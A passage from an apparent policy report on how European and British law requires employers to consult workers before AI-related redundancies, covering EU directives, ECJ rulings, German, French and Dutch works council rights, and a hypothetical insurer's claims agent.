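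Online job adverts are quicker still, because the National Labor Exchange, a database run by state agencies and an employers' association, updates every day. A sudden drop in adverts for claims handlers might reveal a hiring freeze months before the wage records did. But one 2024 analysis that Beech cites estimated that 18 to 22 percent of online adverts were for jobs that companies never intended to fill.

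To estimate AI's part in the changes, Palagashvili recommended linking employers' survey answers to hiring and wage data and comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. If jobs handling claims fell by 12 percent at insurers using AI agents and by 4 percent at other insurers, the 8-point difference would be a first estimate of AI's effect. This assumes that the jobs would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups. The estimate would be too low if the insurers using AI had taken customers from the others, because some of the others' job losses would then also be due to AI. But nobody would have to guess the cause of a particular layoff, and employers would have less to gain from slanting their answers.

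The usage data that AI companies hold could improve this comparison. A provider can see within days that customers have started sending it insurance claims, and the amount of work the AI does would separate light users from heavy ones much better than a yes-or-no question. The data would not show whether a handler was checking each claim or had already left, and a developer gets no usage data from a company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. A provider also cannot always identify the employer, since Calder might buy its agent from a software company that pays for the underlying model under its own name. To measure any effect on jobs, the providers and the state would have to work together to match the providers' customers to the employers in the state's wage records.

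## Requiring talks before redundancies are decided

An employer has usually made its decision by the time a layoff notice or a report to the state is due. European law requires an employer considering a large round of dismissals to discuss it with workers' representatives earlier, while it can still change its mind. This moves the duty from the date of the job losses back towards the date of the plan. How early the talks must start depends on when the employer is considered to have a plan.

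### What the Directive requires

EU countries first agreed common rules on large dismissals in 1975. The current version is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998), known as the Collective Redundancies Directive. Each member state has to write it into national law, and may make that law more generous to workers. The directive covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker, and each country chooses one of two ways to count them.

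| Counting period | Size of the workplace | Dismissals that set off the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 to 99 workers | 10 |
| 30 days | 100 to 299 workers | 10 percent of the workforce |
| 30 days | 300 workers or more | 30 |
| 90 days | Any size | 20 |

These thresholds are far lower than the American ones. An insurer that dismisses 300 of the 1,200 people at one office owes no federal notice in the US, but 300 is ten times the European threshold. The choice of counting period matters more for gradual cuts. The office of 600 that lays off nine people a month never reaches 30 in 30 days, but its third batch takes it past 20 in 90 days. Neither method counts vacancies that the employer leaves unfilled. Both count other departures that the employer initiates, such as severance deals it presses on people, if there are also at least five ordinary redundancies.

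Above the threshold, the employer must begin talks "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The talks must at least cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and helping those who go, for example by retraining them. The two sides don't have to agree in the end, so this is consultation and not co-determination. The employer must give the representatives all relevant information and put six things in writing:

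- the reasons for the dismissals
- how many workers will go, and in which categories
- how many it normally employs, and in which categories
- the period over which the dismissals will happen
- how it will select people, where national law leaves that to the employer
- how it will calculate any redundancy pay beyond what national law or practice already sets.

The employer must give written reasons whatever the cause, so blaming weak sales instead of AI doesn't reduce the paperwork. The reasons can still be vague, since the list of required information doesn't mention technology. A works council that wanted the results of Calder's trials would have to argue that they were relevant information, and might need help to interpret them. The Directive allows, but doesn't require, countries to let representatives call in experts.

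The public authority, usually the employment service, gets two documents. The first is an early copy of everything on the list except the redundancy pay. Agence Europe's *Obligation to provide prior information on proposed collective redundancies* reports that the Court of Justice has ruled that this copy is only meant to help the authority anticipate the consequences, and gives individual workers no protection. The second is a formal notification, which also describes the talks. Dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days after this notification, and the authority must use that time to look for solutions. Countries may let the authority shorten the wait, or extend it to 60 days or more. National Law Review's *Mass Dismissal Notification Failures Render Collective Redundancies Invalid* (2025) reports that the Court issued two rulings in October 2025 that made dismissals invalid when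 the employer had made mistakes in the notification.

### Talks come before the letters

For years, most German lawyers thought that a redundancy happened on the worker's last day, so an employer could send the dismissal letters first, then consult and notify while people worked out their notice. The European Court of Justice ended this practice in *Irmtraud Junk v Wolfgang Kühnel* (2005).

Junk was a care assistant at a home-care company that became insolvent in 2002. On June 19, the liquidator told the works council that he would end all the remaining contracts. He sent Junk her letter on June 27 and notified the labour office on August 27, 34 days before she and her colleagues were due to leave. If the redundancy counted as happening on her last day, he had notified the office in time.

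The European Court of Justice held that a redundancy happens when the employer gives the worker notice. An employer that sends a dismissal letter has already decided on the dismissal and is no longer just contemplating it. Workers' representatives would also find it much harder to get a decision withdrawn than to get a plan dropped. The Court treated the duty to seek an agreement as a duty to negotiate, so an employer can't send any dismissal letters until the talks are over and it has notified the public authority. It may then send them during the 30 days after that notification.

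Suppose Calder wants 100 of its German claims handlers to leave at the end of June, each with three months' notice. The notice letters must go out by the end of March. If the talks take two months, they have to start by late January, before the agent begins work in March. Under the US federal rules, the first warning would come in April.

The ruling also changed practice in Britain, where many employers had been issuing redundancy notices timed to expire when the consultation period ended. The haulage magazine Commercial Motor told its readers that they could no longer rely on this.

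### How firm the plan has to be

The European Court of Justice's best-known ruling on when talks must start is *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK ry and Others v Fujitsu Siemens Computers Oy* (2009), usually called Akavan. On December 7, 1999, senior executives of the computer maker Fujitsu Siemens's Dutch parent company proposed disposing of its factory at Kilo in Finland. The parent's board backed the proposal a week later, without taking a specific decision about the site. The Finnish subsidiary offered talks the same day and held them from December 20 to January 31. On February 1, the subsidiary's board decided to end almost all its operations in Finland, and about 450 of the 490 staff lost their jobs. The unions argued that the parent had made the real decision in December and that the talks had come too late to matter.

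The European Court of Justice saw risks in starting talks too early or too late. Talks that start too early alarm staff, restrict the firm's freedom to reorganise and leave little to discuss, because nobody knows which jobs are at risk. Once a business decision has made dismissals necessary, it is too late for a useful discussion of how to avoid them. The Court concluded that an employer must start talks once it has taken "a strategic or commercial decision compelling him to contemplate" collective redundancies.

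A lot depends on whether a decision makes an employer consider dismissals or makes them unavoidable. Deciding to sell a factory is probably the first kind, since a buyer might keep the staff, while deciding to move all its production abroad is closer to the second. The law firm CMS called the ruling "somewhat confused" about when the duty arises.

The Court also held that an employer can't delay the talks because it is not yet able to provide all six items on the list, since it can supply information as it emerges. In a corporate group, the subsidiary that employs the workers has to consult them, even if its parent made the decision and failed to tell it. But the duty starts only when it is known which subsidiary will be affected. If a multinational insurer's head office decided to buy an AI agent to handle claims in 12 countries, no national company would have to open talks until it was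 clear which company's staff might lose their jobs.

In March 2010, Finland's Supreme Court ordered Fujitsu to pay the dismissed workers almost €3 million, according to vLex's *Collective Redundancies*.

A Spanish case has since moved the point at which talks must start earlier. Houthoff's *Consultation obligation from the time of collective redundancy plan* (2024) describes a hotel operator, Resorts Mallorca, that went from 20 hotels to seven in the last months of 2019. It invited its head office staff to apply for jobs with the company taking over some of the hotels, and nine moved. In January 2020 it dismissed another nine without holding collective talks.

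The Court ruled in February 2024 that the decision to open negotiations to transfer the hotels could have triggered the duty to hold talks, because fewer hotels would foreseeably mean less work at head office. It left the final assessment to the Spanish court. Houthoff, a Dutch law firm, concludes that the mere possibility of enough job losses triggers the duty. The German labour law institute HSI (2024) adds that talks must come before the employer offers voluntary moves, because the talks are meant to cover ways of avoiding dismissals, and such offers are one of those ways.

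Employers' lawyers disliked the ruling. De Koster's *When to start consultations on a prospective and potential collective lay-off* warns that cautious firms may now open talks about mergers and outsourcing deals that lead to no job losses, and so cause needless unrest. The Court accepted the same concern in Akavan. But the hotel operator had given up 13 of its 20 hotels, so someone there had very probably considered what this meant for the head office.

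### An AI trial with no staffing decision

None of these cases involved new technology, so applying them to AI is a matter of inference. Calder's position would probably change as follows.

| What Calder has done | Does it have to open talks about redundancies? |
|---|---|
| Tested the agent on old claims | Almost certainly not: the test doesn't compel it to consider anything |
| Run the agent beside its handlers on live claims, measuring accuracy | Probably not, though staff can guess the purpose |
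| Signed a five-year contract that pays for itself only with a third fewer handlers | Probably yes, even if nobody has written down a headcount |
| Costed 300 layoffs in a spreadsheet | Yes, once directors take it up; open to dispute while only the claims department has seen it |
| Offered voluntary severance to bring the 300 down | Yes, and the talks should have come before the offer |

The second and third rows matter most. A firm can run a trial for a year, let handlers leave without replacing them and truthfully report that it has no plan to dismiss anyone. By the end, it has often made the expensive commitments, and the talks can only settle who loses their job. The purpose of the trial is a better guide to the firm's intentions than the size of the trial. If the insurer will judge the agent by how many handlers it saves, it is already contemplating fewer handlers.

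A firm that understands this will leave headcount out of its trial documents, much as Calder's head of claims could avoid asking for a costed proposal. A drafter could prevent this by choosing an event that the employer can't avoid recording, such as the first use of a system on live work that staff now do, and requiring a staffing forecast at that point, even if the forecast is "no change". Some forecasts would be wrong, but a works council could question them.

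Current practice is far from this, at least in Britain. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres and interviewed union representatives at eight of them. In many cases, employers consulted the representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. The software scored employees' calls and did not replace anyone, so there were no redundancies to discuss. But the sequence would be the same for a system that replaced workers, and the contract would be signed before talks began.

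### From Vredeling to Vilvoorde

The European Commission tried to deal with this earlier stage in 1980, when it proposed a directive that became known by the name of Henk Vredeling, the Dutch commissioner behind it. Large companies with subsidiaries would have had to regularly inform their workers' representatives about the whole business, including plans for new working methods and technology, and consult them before making decisions that would seriously affect staff, even if no one faced dismissal. Under such a rule, Calder could not have treated the choice of a claims agent as a purely technical purchase.

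Employers' organisations and multinational companies, many of them American, lobbied hard against the proposal. The Commission produced a weaker version in 1983, but the British government still opposed it. The proposal needed the agreement of every member state, and ministers gave up on it in 1986.

The idea of requiring talks before redundancies are decided returned because of Renault's closure of its car plant at Vilvoorde, near Brussels. Renault announced the closure on February 27, 1997, with the loss of about 3,100 jobs, and the workers found out at about the same time as the press. EU rules on collective redundancies already existed, and courts in Belgium and France found that Renault had failed to consult properly, but the plant still closed.

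The Commission proposed a general directive the following year, and the EU adopted it in March 2002 as the Information and Consultation Directive (2002/14/EC). Each country chooses whether to apply it to firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, and it sets no minimum number of job losses. Employers must inform workers' representatives about how the business is likely to develop. They must also consult them on how employment is likely to change, especially where jobs are under threat, and on decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised. The two sides must aim for an agreement on those decisions, as they must over redundancies.

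This fills much of the gap in the table. Calder's year of trials might not count as contemplating redundancies, but a plan to hand routine claims to an agent would very probably be a substantial change in how claims work is organised. In some countries works councils have stronger rights over new technology, even where it cuts no jobs. The weakness is that countries decide most of the detail, including what happens to employers that ignore the duty. Vilvoorde also showed that a court can find a breach without saving any jobs.

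### The British rules after the Employment Rights Act

Britain kept its consultation law when it left the EU, and changed parts of it in the Employment Rights Act 2025. According to the UK government's *Factsheet*, an employer must consult if it proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days. Talks must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal if there are 20 to 99 redundancies, and at least 45 days before if there are 100 or more. The employer must also tell the government by the same deadlines and before giving anyone notice of dismissal, and failing to do so can be a crime.

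The British duty to consult starts when an employer is "proposing" redundancies, which CMS notes the courts have taken to mean something firmer than contemplating them. The 30- and 45-day minimums are counted back from the date the jobs end, like American notice. The law also requires talks to begin in good time, but an employer that looked only at the minimum could open them on May 1 for people leaving on June 15. By May 1, Calder's agent would have been handling claims for two months.

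The Act doubled the maximum compensation for failing to consult from April 2026. At present, an insurer can make 15 people redundant at each of 16 branches, 240 in all, without consulting anyone. From 2027, employers will also have to consult when redundancies across the whole organisation reach a set number. The government has proposed either a single figure between 250 and 1,000 or a scale of 250, 500 or 750 depending on the employer's size. Its consultation on the proposals closed on May 21, 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. The insurer would still not have to consult under any of these options, because its 240 redundancies fall below the lowest proposed threshold.

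An organisation-wide threshold would add few consultations. The Department for Business and Trade's *Threshold for triggering collective redundancy obligations* (2026) estimates 97 more a year with a threshold of 250 redundancies, and 19 more with a threshold of 1,000. About 3,900 employers notified the government of collective redundancies in the year to November 2025. The original bill would have set the threshold at 20 redundancies anywhere in the organisation, but ministers dropped that version. In the Trades Union Congress's response, which has the same title, Sharp calls for a much more ambitious figure and points out that Tesco and Network Rail already consult over fewer than 20 job losses.

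The government favours a high threshold because very large employers might otherwise be consulting all the time. That is a fair objection when the redundancies are unrelated. It is less persuasive when an employer is gradually moving one kind of work to AI across all its branches, because one continuing discussion would suit that employer better than a series of separate ones.

### Whether talks change the outcome

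The Department for Business and Trade estimates that setting the new threshold at 250 would benefit workers by about £450 million a year, which it divides into three parts.

| Source of the gain to workers | Estimated value per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancies happen later | £261.0 million | 58 percent |
| Redundancy payments are larger | £174.5 million | 39 percent |
| Redundancies don't happen | £14.7 million | 3 percent |

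The last figure could be from zero to £29.4 million. These are modelled values, which the Department admits may be too high, and they don't measure what past talks achieved. But they show that the government expects consultation mostly to provide time and money to people who will lose their jobs anyway.

The evidence that talks save jobs is weaker. The Department cites case studies from 1999 and a 2025 survey by CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, as signs that they can. Sharp goes further and argues that effective consultation often means fewer job losses, though a union federation would be expected to take that view. Talks could plausibly save jobs by drawing attention to vacancies elsewhere in the firm, which managers may overlook when they focus on saving wages. CIPD found that 70 percent of human resources professionals thought their organisation had no clear strategy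 for moving people between jobs.

The Department estimates that holding all 97 extra consultations would cost £216,000 a year, or about £2,200 each. The delay and the larger payments would cost employers far more, and their net cost would be about £132 million a year.

Some of the jobs that talks save come at other people's expense. The Department lists restricting recruitment and ending casual work among the usual alternatives to redundancy. If Calder's works council persuaded it to stop hiring and keep 100 handlers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, the council would have done its job, but young applicants and agency staff would bear the loss.

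Recent AI-related cuts in Europe suggest that talks affect how people leave more than whether they leave. After six months of talks, Allianz Partners still plans to cut jobs, largely through severance deals and early retirement. In September 2025, Lufthansa told investors that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by 2030, most of them in Germany, partly because of greater use of AI. It promised to work out the details with employee representatives. The long timetable leaves room for retirements and retraining, but Lufthansa had already given investors the number of cuts before those talks began.

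The clearest recent case of a challenge that changed the number of redundancies comes from outside Europe. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and let the 45 workers keep their jobs.

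One small case can't show how often this happens, and the union forced the reversal through a dispute after the bank had announced its decision. But the bank had misjudged its own workload, and the people answering the phones knew it. An employer that has just installed an AI system is quite likely to be in the same position, and Freeman and Lazear expected talks to help in such situations.

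## Giving works councils rights over new AI systems

Under the European rules on redundancies, an employer can test an AI system for a year before consulting anyone, because it can say it isn't yet considering dismissals. Germany, France and the Netherlands close part of this gap with duties that begin when an employer plans to introduce new technology, even if no one will lose a job. These duties give rights to works councils and similar elected bodies, so they don't help workers without one. In Germany, fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council.

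### What German works councils are entitled to

Germany's Works Constitution Act contains five rights that matter most when an employer introduces AI.

| Section | What sets it off | What the council gets | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Plans for new equipment or work processes, including the use of AI | Information and documents, then consultation | The employer decides |
| 92 | Staffing plans | Information on present and future staffing needs, then consultation | The employer decides |
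| 80(3) | The council has to assess an AI system | An expert, at the employer's expense | A labour court decides |
| 87(1) no. 6 | A system that can monitor staff | A say equal to the employer's | A conciliation committee decides |
| 111 and 112 | A major change to the operation | Talks about the change and about compensation | A conciliation committee can impose compensation but can't stop the change |

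The conciliation committee has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, whose vote breaks a tie.

Under section 90, the employer has to discuss its plans early enough for the council's objections to influence them. Calder would probably have to tell its German council about the agent by September, when the head of claims asked for a costed proposal, and arguably earlier, when Calder planned its trials. The council could then suggest that the agent handle only broken windscreens for the first year. Calder would have to consider the suggestion but could reject it.

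Section 92 comes closest to covering Calder's spreadsheet, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires the employer to give the council full information, based on documents, about its future staffing needs and the measures that follow from them. The duty applies regardless of the number of job losses, so it covers the 200 posts that Calder plans to leave empty as well as the 300 layoffs. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have a finance committee, which normally meets every month. The employer must tell the committee about rationalisation plans and new working methods unless this would endanger trade secrets.

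A council that obtains Calder's trial results may not be able to interpret them. An error rate of 3 percent could be better or worse than the handlers' own, depending on which claims the agent saw. Before June 18, 2021, German councils could call in an expert to assess AI, but they had to show that they needed one. The law now assumes that need whenever a council has to assess AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use* summarises the change. The council and the employer still have to agree on details such as the fee, so an unwilling employer can cause some delay.

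### Agreement where a system can monitor staff

The council's strongest right over technology is co-determination, but it applies to systems that monitor people. The Act, written long before modern AI, refers to devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts include any system suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that 80 percent of IT applications can reveal something about their users' behaviour or performance. If that is roughly right, most workplace software needs the council's agreement.

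Calder's agent would almost certainly qualify, because it passes difficult claims to a handler and records who took each one, how long they spent on it and whether they overruled the agent. Calder could not switch it on in Germany until the works council agreed or the conciliation committee ruled.

This right has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court held that an employer did not need the works council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

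A bigger problem is that a say over monitoring does little to protect what the handlers care about, which is their jobs. The conciliation committee could forbid Calder to use the agent's records in appraisals or make it delete them after a month, but it could not order Calder to keep 100 handlers. A system that settles a windscreen claim without a handler may also record nothing about staff, so the council's claim to a say on this ground weakens as AI takes over more of a job.

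In practice, the right gives a council more power than this suggests, because a council that can delay the launch can ask for other things in return for its agreement. It might agree quickly to the rules on data if Calder promised retraining. But that bargaining power depends on how much Calder minds the delay, so a drafter who wants councils to negotiate over job losses would do better to give them that right directly.

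### Compensation for a major change

Sections 111 and 112 deal with jobs more directly. They apply to companies with more than 20 employees and cover important changes to how an operation is organised or equipped, as well as entirely new working methods. An insurer that hands routine claims to an AI agent would probably be making both kinds of change. In companies with more than 300 employees, the council can hire a consultant.

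The two sides negotiate the change separately from a plan to compensate the people it harms. If they can't agree on the change, the conciliation committee can only mediate. It can make a binding decision on compensation, taking account of the workers' chances of finding another job and what the company can afford. An employer that goes ahead without trying to agree on the change may owe payments to the workers it dismisses.

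If the change consists only of cutting staff, the council can force a compensation plan only above a certain number of dismissals, which is 60 at a site with 400 employees. Calder's plan to dismiss 100 German handlers would exceed that number. Departures that Calder arranged by mutual agreement would also count as dismissals, but posts left empty after resignations would not. Because Calder is also changing how it handles claims, the threshold may not apply.

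### French consultation before a launch

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult the *comité social et économique* (CSE), an elected staff committee, before they introduce new technology. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) stresses that a company can't implement the project during the consultation.

The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer pays 80 percent of the expert's fee and the committee pays the rest from its own budget. If the committee misses the deadline, its opinion counts as negative, but the employer may go ahead despite a negative opinion. A French committee has less power than a German council using section 87, but its consultation has a known end date.

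Most of the disputes are about when a trial becomes a launch. In January 2024, a company told its committee about a project to deploy several AI applications. The committee later went to court because the company had started using the tools without waiting for its opinion. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French legal journal, the company argued that the tools were still being tested and so needed no consultation.

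On February 14, 2025, a judge in Nanterre ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over. Because some of them had been in use for several months, the judge saw the pilot as the first stage of the rollout rather than a test the company needed in order to finish its proposal, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. Ogletree Deakins, an employers' law firm, says the company also had to pay a fine.

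French courts have since ruled on several other cases, mostly in urgent proceedings.

| Ruling | What the employer did | Did it have to consult? |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Introduced generative AI at a press group | Yes; the judge suspended the tools |
| Paris, September 2025 | Installed a new version of a human resources chatbot | No |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Replaced its skills software with two new programs for all staff | Yes |
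| Paris, February 2026 | Offered Microsoft's Copilot 365 to volunteers for four months | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | Gave journalists an AI editing assistant | Yes; the court suspended the tools |

The common test in these cases is whether the tool changes people's work. In the January case, the old software already used AI and the new programs added little. The judge still required consultation because the company was extending the software to all its staff and would use the data in annual appraisals. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that the rule on new technologies can now apply even when a company is not introducing one. In the chatbot case, consultation was not required because the update added nothing likely to affect employees.

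The Copilot ruling is the most useful one for employers. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains the judge's two reasons for finding that Copilot was not an important project. The trial was short and voluntary, and the company had not decided whether to adopt the tool. Copilot was also a general assistant that did not affect particular tasks or jobs. The committee feared that jobs would disappear or become less skilled, but the judge found this too hypothetical and did not accept that higher productivity is in itself a health risk.

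The committee in that case argued that Copilot was an important project affecting working conditions, and did not rely on the separate rule about new technology. CMS thinks the committee would have lost under that rule too, because it requires a new tool to have foreseeable effects on staff. That may be right for a general assistant, but under the later appeal ruling, "new technology" includes anything new to the company, even if the rest of the industry already uses it and some staff have tried it on their own initiative.

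In France, an employer would probably have to consult its works council about a trial of an AI agent on live claims, because the trial concerns a specific job, handlers can't opt out, and its purpose is to see how much of their work the agent can do. The redundancy rules in the previous section probably would not apply to the trial, so a duty triggered by new technology starts the talks months earlier.

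Disputes over consultation have continued despite the rulings. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, a union at RATP, which runs most of Paris's public transport, formally warned management, alleging that the company had deployed AI without consulting the elected representatives. Solidaires, a French union federation, devotes a chapter of its guide on AI to employers that "forget" to consult.

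### From a new tool to 19 lost jobs

The press group in the Créteil case was Infopro Digital, which publishes trade titles including *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*. Later events there are the best available example of how a consultation about a tool relates to job cuts, though much of the account comes from unions and staff representatives, who were in dispute with the company.

For months, management denied that generative AI was a new technology that required consultation. On July 15, 2025, the court ruled against management. SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement on behalf of the journalists' representatives, quotes the court's finding that AI was likely to affect working conditions in the press.

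The consultations began in late September and the experts worked for two months. By early December, the committees at both subsidiaries involved had given negative opinions, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). Nearly five months passed between the court's order and the opinions, about half of that before the consultations started.

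On May 4, 2026, the company announced that it would abolish all 19 permanent posts for sub-editors, who check, correct and lay out articles. Five new "edition heads" would work with AI across 26 titles. SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026) points out that management cited a technological change to justify the cuts, although it had argued the year before that the technology was not new. In 2024, the two subsidiaries made operating profits before interest, tax and depreciation of €38.4 million on sales of €141.6 million.

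The company opened the redundancy procedure a few days later, and only then showed the representatives how the AI worked. Bouvines (2026), in *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage*, adds that testing was still under way and that the company had offered other jobs to 12 of the 19. On September 15, a judge suspended a plan to cut eight posts at one of the subsidiaries, according to Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026).

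The 2025 consultation gave the sub-editors' representatives two months with an expert and reason to expect trouble, but the sub-editors themselves had little warning. According to the staff representatives, the company had classed sub-editing as an at-risk occupation and promised retraining, but abolished the posts before any retraining began. A rule requiring employers to attach a staffing forecast to any consultation on AI would have obliged Infopro to state in September 2025 how many jobs it expected to cut, or to say that it expected to cut none and then explain the cuts eight months later.

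### The Dutch right to advise

Dutch companies with at least 50 staff must have a works council and ask for its advice before they introduce important new technology, early enough for the advice to significantly affect the decision. If management decides against the advice, it must wait a month before acting. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, which can make the company withdraw a decision that the company could not reasonably have reached.

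For systems that monitor staff or process their personal data, the company needs the council's consent or a court's permission. This is similar to the German rule and has the same weakness for AI that replaces people. The appeal is more interesting because it gives an advisory right some force without a veto. Councils receive many documents under these rules, and Ploum, a Dutch law firm, suggests that they use AI to find the main points in a request for advice, though they have to be careful with confidential documents.

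### European rules for particular systems

The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. High-risk systems include those that help to hire, promote or dismiss people, assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or evaluate their performance. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest. Either date may since have changed.

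Even where the duty applies, the employer has to tell people that they will be subject to the system but doesn't have to hold talks or forecast the effect on jobs. Freshfields finds it unclear whether the Act creates an information duty of its own. The firm also notes that the Act doesn't affect national consultation rights, so a German or French employer still has all the duties to its works council described above.

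Calder's claims agent would probably not be high-risk under the employment rules, because it assesses claims, not employees. Those rules would then not entitle the claims handlers to know about the agent, even though it replaces them. Calder would have to tell them if it bought software that distributed the remaining claims according to each handler's past speed.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for a smaller group, people who find work through apps such as delivery and ride-hailing services. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also consult workers'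 representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the representatives' expert. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still calling on governments to adopt the national laws urgently (*EU*, 2026).

The planned Quality Jobs Act might extend some of this to ordinary employees. The Commission began a second round of consultation with unions and employers in July 2026. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) describes plans for rules on AI in staff management, remote work and the right to disconnect after hours. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, but there was no sign by December 5 that it had. After adoption, the European Parliament and national governments would still have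 to agree on a text.

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Aloisi and De Stefano call for reforms that would require employers to reveal which systems they use and which data and criteria shape important decisions, assess the risks before introducing a system, and suspend it if it causes harm. Unions expect the reforms to deliver less. The director of a Finnish union office in Brussels told Demokraatti in *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she feared the political climate would water them down, and Finunions complains in *Komission työohjelma painottaa edelleen kilpailukykyä ja sääntelyn purkamista* (2026) that the Commission's work programme contains few binding proposals that matter to employees.

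Even the ambitious version is about algorithmic management, software that directs or assesses workers. Aloisi and De Stefano consider such software a more urgent issue for millions of people than the number of jobs that might disappear. They may be right, but unless the Act also covered systems that take over work, it would do little for workers whose tasks are given to AI.

The definition would also determine how many employers had duties. In an October 2026 EU survey, 42 percent of small and medium-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compared earlier surveys of algorithmic management and found estimates ranging from 14.5 percent of firms to more than half, depending on the questions and who answered them. A government estimating the cost of a new duty would first have to choose among these estimates.

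### Evidence that involving workers helps

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez) describes an OECD experiment on consulting workers, in which workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to the system's design affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

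Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity gains. This slightly overstates the result, because the gains were only what participants expected from a simulated system. All three firms were in one industry in a country with a long tradition of works councils, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. No one's job was at stake either, and it is harder to compromise over whether a department should exist than over a schedule.

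The OECD's surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries are broader but less conclusive. *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that worker consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers, but firms that consult may also be better employers in other ways. The surveys are also several years old.

The evidence on whether works councils hold back technology is mixed. Using a large 2016 employer survey, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, having a council was associated with more digital technology. They attribute this to councils favouring technology that makes work easier and resisting other kinds. EPRS notes that unionised workplaces often use more algorithmic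 management. Large companies are more likely to have both unions and such software, which may account for much of this difference.

The German result predates today's AI, and a difference in equipment isn't necessarily a loss, because a council would lower the average whether it talked an employer out of a bad system or blocked a good one. Still, if councils are choosing technology that suits current staff, they are likely to be least receptive to systems that replace those workers.

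### Told too late or held up too long

Workers' representatives complain that employers consult them only after choosing a system. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, wants representatives to have technical support and to take part before employers buy a system. Call centre unions in Britain told Pannini and Benassi much the same.

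*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024), a study of logistics, divides the introduction of algorithmic management into three phases: managers set the goals, the firm produces the data, and the firm uses the data. A works council that first hears about an AI system when it is installed can still influence what happens to the data, but managers have already set the goals.

Employers complain that works council rights delay AI projects. Covington (2026), a law firm that advises companies, warns that these rights may significantly affect project timetables in Germany. The Works Constitution Act sets no deadline for an agreement on monitoring, and a conciliation committee can take months. Ius Laboris reports the argument that this puts German companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The delay is shorter in France, where Mondaq tells employers to expect one month,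 or two if the works council appoints an expert.

Both complaints often result from consulting too late. Suppose Calder had a French office and asked its committee for an opinion in September, when it estimated the cost of its plan. The committee would have to answer by November, even if it used an expert, and Calder would lose no time because the agent was not due to start until March. If Calder waited until the agent was ready in March, the committee would hear about it too late to change anything, and Calder would have to keep a finished system idle until May. Infopro lost more time by refusing to consult than it would have by consulting at the start.

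But early talks can leave little to discuss, as the European Court of Justice warned in Akavan. In September, Calder doesn't yet know how the agent handles real collisions, so an expert would have little to examine.

A drafter could therefore split the duty in two. The employer would give the council a short notice before any trial on live work, stating the trial's purpose and how the employer will judge success. The full consultation would take place once the trial had produced results and before the employer signed a long contract. It would include a staffing forecast and have a two-month limit like the French one. Some French collective agreements already provide for the early notice. CMS, which usually takes the employers' side, recommends it, arguing that a committee that knows about a test is less likely to demand a consultation while the test is still running.

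A time limit protects employers from councils that stall, but it can also reward employers that supply poor information and wait for the limit to expire. The period should therefore start only when the council has the trial results and the forecast, and a judge should be able to settle disputes about whether the information is complete.

A national rule also covers only a multinational's workers in that country. Calder could switch the agent on for its 800 handlers in New York, who have no works council, while it was still negotiating in Germany. The German council could then ask what had happened to the New York jobs, but the New York handlers would know only what Calder chose to tell them, unless a union had bargained for more.

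## Bargaining for notice of new technology

The US has no works councils like those in Germany or France, and no federal law requires an employer to tell its workers that it is buying a system to do their work. Unionized workers can instead negotiate a contract that requires this notice. Some American unions have done so for decades, and several have added AI to their notice clauses since 2023.

### What US law makes employers discuss

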